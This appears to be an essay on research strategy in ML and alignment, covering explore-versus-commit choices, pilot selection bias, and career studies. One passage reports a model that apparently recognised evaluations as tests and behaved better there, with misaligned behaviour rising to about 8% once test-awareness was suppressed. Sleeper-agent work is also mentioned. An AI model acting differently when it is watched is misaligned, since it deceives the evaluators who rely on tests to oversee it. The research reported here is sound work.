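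The change in behaviour may be small. In one of Wu's examples, a valid approach produces on average two successes per unit of time if the problem is easy and one if it is hard. The best policy is to spend 1.06 units of time on the first approach and the same on the second, then divide another 0.13 between them before starting a third, which raises the threshold for each by only about 6%. The threshold can rise further when the easy and hard versions call for very different amounts of effort, because it always lies between the amounts best for each.

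In Wu's model, a researcher never stops looking for new approaches if "hard" means the problem is slow to solve, but eventually stops if it means the problem is impossible. Wu also finds that people stay with each approach too long when they do all the work of finding new ones but receive only part of the reward. A junior researcher on a supervisor's project might be in this position, which would be another reason to make switching the default at the end of a sprint.

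Wu's basic model assumes that the flaws in different approaches are independent, which wasn't true of Steinhardt's months of failed attempts on one problem. It also leaves out why an attempt failed, which researchers can often find out. Steinhardt points out that a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a general approach. If a method has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, there are 1,000 versions of it, and one attempt tests only 0.1% of them. Finding the cause of the failure may rule out hundreds of versions at once, or show that a small change would fix the problem.

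Steinhardt sees discouragement after a few failures as a good reason to try to show that an approach *can't* work, but not as enough to rule it out. Steinhardt often becomes more optimistic after trying and failing to show this. One way to try is to measure a ceiling on the approach's performance by replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats. For example, a researcher may want to edit a summary of the request that the chat model may store at the end of the user's turn. They could first replace all the activations at that position with those from a different request. If the answer doesn't change, a more delicate edit there is unlikely to change it, so there is little point in trying many.

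### The best of ten pilots

Researchers can also go wrong by believing a pilot that succeeded by chance. Suppose all ten directions in the log are worthless and each pilot's result is random noise around zero. The best of the ten results will still be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero on average. If the researcher sets the threshold for a promising result so that a worthless direction has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If AI agents score 150 worthless methods using the same threshold, several will almost certainly pass.

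Before committing to a direction, the researcher should write down what result would count as success, then test the best pilot again on new data. A worthless direction has a 5% chance of passing this second test, so the chance of being misled falls from 40% to 2%. Rerunning the analysis on the same examples wouldn't have the same effect, because any luck in those examples would still be there. Researchers working with prompts should write new ones, and those training models should also use new random seeds.

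The fresh test can also reject good directions. Suppose one direction in ten is good, and each test passes 80% of good directions and 5% of worthless ones. Then 64% of the directions that pass the pilot are good. Of those that also pass the fresh test, 97% are good, but the fresh test rejects a fifth of the good directions that passed the pilot. That loss is probably worth accepting if the fresh test takes two days and the commitment would take two months. It makes less sense if the next step is only another two-day experiment, which could itself serve as the fresh test.

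Picking the best pilot is still much better than picking at random. If true quality varies between directions as much as pilot results vary by chance, the best of ten pilots will on average show twice its direction's real advantage, but that direction will still be about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical one. The researcher should therefore plan the second test for a smaller effect than the pilot showed. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many examples, so testing a very weak effect could go on almost indefinitely. The researcher can avoid this by setting a maximum number of examples in advance and dropping the direction if the result is still unclear when they run out.

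## When committing early is better

Ten pilots and a fresh test of the best one can easily take a month. That month is worthwhile only if starting a new project takes relatively little effort and a quick experiment can show which projects deserve more work, and critics of the advice to explore first doubt both.

### The cost of starting again

Perez's estimate for newcomers implies that the first 20 hours a week on a project go to keeping up with it. Someone working 40 hours would get about 20 useful hours from one project and none from two at once. Perez thinks output grows faster than hours beyond that point. A researcher who works 60 or more has the whole codebase in mind, can build on earlier experiments, and gets better ideas from colleagues.

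These are rough figures from a conversation. They are evidence against running projects in parallel, but are less relevant to trying them one after another. Suppose a newcomer has twelve weeks and needs three days to get up to speed on any new project. Committing on the first day leaves 57 useful days out of 60. Trying four projects for a week each and then staying with the best leaves 42 useful days on that one. That project would have to be worth about 36% more per day than an average project to make up the difference.

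The best of four projects is on average about one standard deviation better than the mean. If the trial weeks produced a perfect ranking of the projects, exploring would be worthwhile once the standard deviation of their value exceeded 35% of the mean. If half the variation in the trial results were noise, the threshold would be about 49%. Projects probably differ by that much. John Schulman, who developed the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, tells researchers to ask whether a project could bring a 10% improvement or a tenfold one.

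But this only justifies exploring at the start. Schulman (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, worries more about people who abandon an idea later, while they are still trying to get it to work. A good idea may show no promising results until every detail is right. Meanwhile, a new idea can look better, mostly because its difficulties haven't appeared yet. In Schulman's experience, switching too often is more common than switching too rarely.

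Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has the opposite impression, that many researchers persist too long on unproductive threads. Neither side offers counts, and each may be right about the people it has met. Schulman wrote the guide in 2017 for newcomers at OpenAI, drawing on his years of inventing algorithms, where one wrong detail can make a working method appear to fail. Someone prompting a trained language model usually finds out sooner whether an idea works.

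Schulman's test is easier to apply than either generalisation. A researcher looking back over several months should find many small dead ends, but should have spent most of the time on projects that produced a paper or a blog post. Researchers are probably switching too much if they spent a large share of the time on projects they dropped for something newer before showing that they failed. A researcher who ran twenty failed pilots in a month would still pass if they spent the next two months completing one project.

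Schulman also suggests spending one day a week on something unrelated to the main project, though he hadn't tried it himself. By Perez's estimate, a newcomer who cut the main project from 40 hours a week to 32 would lose 8 of their 20 useful hours. An experienced researcher who needed only five hours to keep up would lose 8 of 35, which is much easier to justify.

### Do quick results lead to the right problems?

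A reader who commented under Perez's interview had a more basic complaint. The reader understood the method as starting with whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. The reader argued that this reliably produces publications people discuss but hardly changes anything, because someone else would probably have done similar work anyway.

Perez replied that people who don't like the resulting research shouldn't take the advice. The advice depends on the belief that some existing research agendas are promising and that too few people are carrying them out. If so, a fast team might double the amount of good work on one of them. Perez agreed that this is the wrong approach for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor or already have enough people. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether alignment research is short of ideas or of people to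 execute them, which pilots can't settle.

It's unclear from the comment which of Perez's projects would have happened anyway, but the interview has some indirect evidence. When another group seems to be doing the same thing, Perez recommends a 30-minute chat with them, and reports that they are almost always solving a somewhat different problem. If the problem is the same and the other group has already made progress, the two should join forces or one should do something else. This reduces duplication, but two groups can still take different approaches to a problem that doesn't matter.

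The amount of easy, unexplored work also changes over time. Perez recalls that there was a lot of it around the time of GPT-3, when few alignment researchers worked on language models. A day of trying things could then achieve more than a day of reasoning about priorities. Perez expects a similar opening whenever a clearly more capable generation of models arrives. Once others have done the easy work, or a safety problem needs solving by a certain date, it makes more sense to start from the problem. Perez gave such a deadline as the reason for working on adversarial robustness in 2024. The interview also includes a warning that choosing a direction purely by results suits junior researchers less well unless a mentor can judge the direction.

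Schulman gives a different reason for starting from a goal. Researchers who look for improvements to the papers they read tend to have the same ideas, because they are all reading the same papers. Someone trying to make a particular thing work for the first time runs into questions that others aren't asking.

In the second half of his PhD, Schulman wanted to make a simulated 3D robot learn to run from scratch. Meanwhile, DeepMind published striking results on Atari games with a method called Q-learning, and many people rushed to improve it. Schulman had already explored Q-learning and judged it unsuitable for the running task, so he kept working on policy gradients, another family of methods. That work led to PPO, which researchers later used to train language models on human feedback.

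This is one person's account of their own success. They committed early to a problem, which made exploring methods more useful because they had a fixed standard for judging each method.

### A goal and a measurable task first

Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind moved in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how the team gave up its aim of reverse-engineering models almost in full. It now wants each project to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and the proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them, the proxy task could be to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it.

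The team's main example of what goes wrong otherwise is its work on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For months in 2024, the researchers kept improving how accurately these tools could reconstruct the activations at a given level of sparsity, but they couldn't tell what a somewhat smaller error meant for anything they wanted to do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

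The team learned more from trying the tools on tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. They were good at finding features nobody had thought to look for, so the researchers kept them for that purpose and cut back the rest of the work. This is a problem for the simplest version of "explore first", because a tight feedback loop, meaning little time between an idea for an experiment and its result, doesn't help much if the result has no clear connection to the goal.

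Having a task from the start still leaves plenty to explore. In one project that the Google DeepMind team supervised, the task was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. The researchers tried several datasets and several methods that failed before finding that removing the unwanted concepts from the activations during training worked.

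The post also allows for projects without a task. Researchers can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, provided they start somewhere likely to matter, such as the behaviour of reasoning models or real cases of deception. Every few days they should ask what the big idea is. At the end they look for a task that would validate what they have found, which can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once. An appendix is more lenient and lets people continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they make a conscious decision to do so.

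One such project began by measuring, word by word, where a reasoning model's predictions diverged from those of the base model it came from. The large differences were concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When the base model continued from "Wait", it was decent at backtracking too. This suggested that the base model could backtrack but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, the researchers let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They found this task only after they had the insight, which the post allows.

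The team no longer considers toy models or very small language models good settings for open-ended exploration, because their quirks may not carry over to the models that matter. A project on them now needs a more convincing goal and task from the start. Nanda's weekend of work on Othello-GPT would have had to meet that standard, although the same post cites the Othello result as an example of what interpretability tools can discover.

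Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works differently. According to Google DeepMind, they take an interesting question, try things until they understand what is going on, and use objective tasks mainly to check the result. One project started from the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear aim for a month or two. The researchers eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant character. They could then measure whether strengthening it would make a model harder to manipulate. The project might have gone nowhere if they had insisted on a task at the beginning.

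Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's can work this way because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models that hardly anyone has studied. Still, the two approaches are more alike than they seem. The Google DeepMind post opens with a case study of the Lindsey team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The post presents this as a good example of goal-driven work, but also reports that it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

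A reader commented on the post that this way of choosing projects would rule out the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. The Google DeepMind team grants that undirected work may produce more of the largest insights, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. Their argument is about the next researcher to join the field. They believe curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value warrants, because researchers enjoy it. Someone unusually good at undirected work could accept this claim about the field's overall balance and carry on as before.

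### When there is no cheap pilot

Some projects can't show anything after two weeks. Perez is wary of slow experiments but makes an exception for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Perez guesses that getting it to work the first time took skilled people at OpenAI many months of full-time effort. For most ideas, researchers should look for a simpler experiment that gives a similar signal.

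A simpler experiment may give the wrong signal. Suppose a project takes six months, has a 30% chance of success, and would be worth 40 months of the researcher's time if it succeeded. Starting at once has an expected net value of 6 months. A two-week pilot that rules out half of the projects that would fail and none that would succeed raises this to 7.6 months. If the pilot also rules out a third of the projects that would succeed, the value falls to 4.2 months. With these numbers, the researcher should skip the pilot if it would rule out more than about 16% of the projects that would succeed.

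If a method works only on large models, a pilot on a small one can easily fail even though the full project might have worked. So a project's expense isn't enough reason to run a pilot first, even though there is more to save. The decision depends on whether the small version can fail for reasons that wouldn't affect the large one. If it can, a researcher might instead test one component, such as whether human raters agree with each other often enough to train on their judgements. A failure there would still count against the full project.

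Conceptual questions, such as which flaw to build into a model organism, are hard to pilot. Evan Hubinger was already on the project during the week of thinking that led to sleeper agents, so the team had committed to building a flawed model before it chose the flaw. If the model is meant to show policymakers a danger, Perez suggests talking to people who know what policymakers would find informative.

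Conceptual uncertainty is a good reason to pause experiments, but a weaker reason to commit months of work. A week of thought takes about as long as a pilot, and the team could have dropped the idea afterward. Thinking first becomes a problem for the people Perez describes elsewhere in the interview, who spend one to three months reading criticisms of every alignment agenda and end up discouraged about all of them.

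### Evidence from scientific careers

None of these people has compared researchers who committed early with similar researchers who explored first. The nearest large-scale evidence comes from studies of whole careers. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied hot streaks, periods in which someone produces their highest-impact works close together. They looked at 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists, and measured impact by auction prices for art, IMDB ratings for films, and citations over ten years for scientific papers.

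To measure how widely people explored, they grouped each person's works into styles or topics and calculated the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of works on topic i. They divided this by log n, where n is the number of works, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. A scientist with six papers scores 0 if all are on one topic, 0.39 if they are split evenly between two topics, and 1 if each is on a different topic. For comparison, they calculated the same scores after assigning each career a random starting date for its hot streak.

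Artists, directors and scientists all worked on more varied things than expected before a hot streak and on less varied things once it began. The chemist John Fenn's work scored 0.55 for variety before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on electrospray ionization, which won him a Nobel prize. Exploration followed by focus raised the chance that a hot streak would start by 20.5% over the baseline for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. Exploration alone and focus alone were each associated with a lower chance than the baseline.

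The increases are relative, so a scientist's 10% chance would become about 12%. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest and the evidence correlational. They adjusted for career stage and the impact of a scientist's work, among other things, but success could still cause the focus rather than result from it. A scientist who makes a discovery is likely to get funding and collaborators to continue that work, and the follow-up papers will be on the same topic and well cited. Scientists did work in larger teams after their hot streaks began.

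One of their less prominent findings is that the topic scientists went on to focus on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had explored. If that also holds over shorter periods, a researcher shouldn't simply commit to whichever pilot gets the most attention.

Studies of specialisation seem to favour committing early. Hill and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* that the further scientists and inventors move from their previous work, the less impact their new work tends to have, which they call the "pivot penalty". People may change fields because their old work was going badly, which would produce the same pattern even if moving did no harm. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the evaluator of an earlier version praised the data but raised other possible explanations, including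 the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The evaluator also thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention, and questioned the analysis's use of journals instead of fields.

*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* gives a sense of how much specialising might help. It compares each researcher with the same person at other times, which removes stable differences in ability. An increase of one standard deviation in specialisation was associated with 25.7% more citations per paper. The advantage was smaller for people later in their careers and for those who published more. But researchers may also specialise when one line of work happens to be going well, which could explain part of the association.

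*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* also found a difference by career stage, with the most productive tenth of scientists switching topics less than average in roughly their first twelve years and more than average later. One explanation the study offers is that young scientists switch because their area is too difficult or doesn't interest them, in which case low productivity would lead to switching, not the other way round.

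The penalty for moving far and the benefit of exploring before a hot streak can both be real. In the careers that Liu and colleagues studied, scientists often focused on a topic they had already worked on, so they were not newcomers when they committed to it. This suggests that early exploration makes a later change of direction smaller.

This evidence can't show how long to explore within a project. Liu and colleagues measured scientists' exploration over two-year periods, each long enough for 52 two-week sprints. They also used data from published papers, so a researcher who tried twenty directions in a month and wrote up only the last would look the same as one who chose it on the first day.
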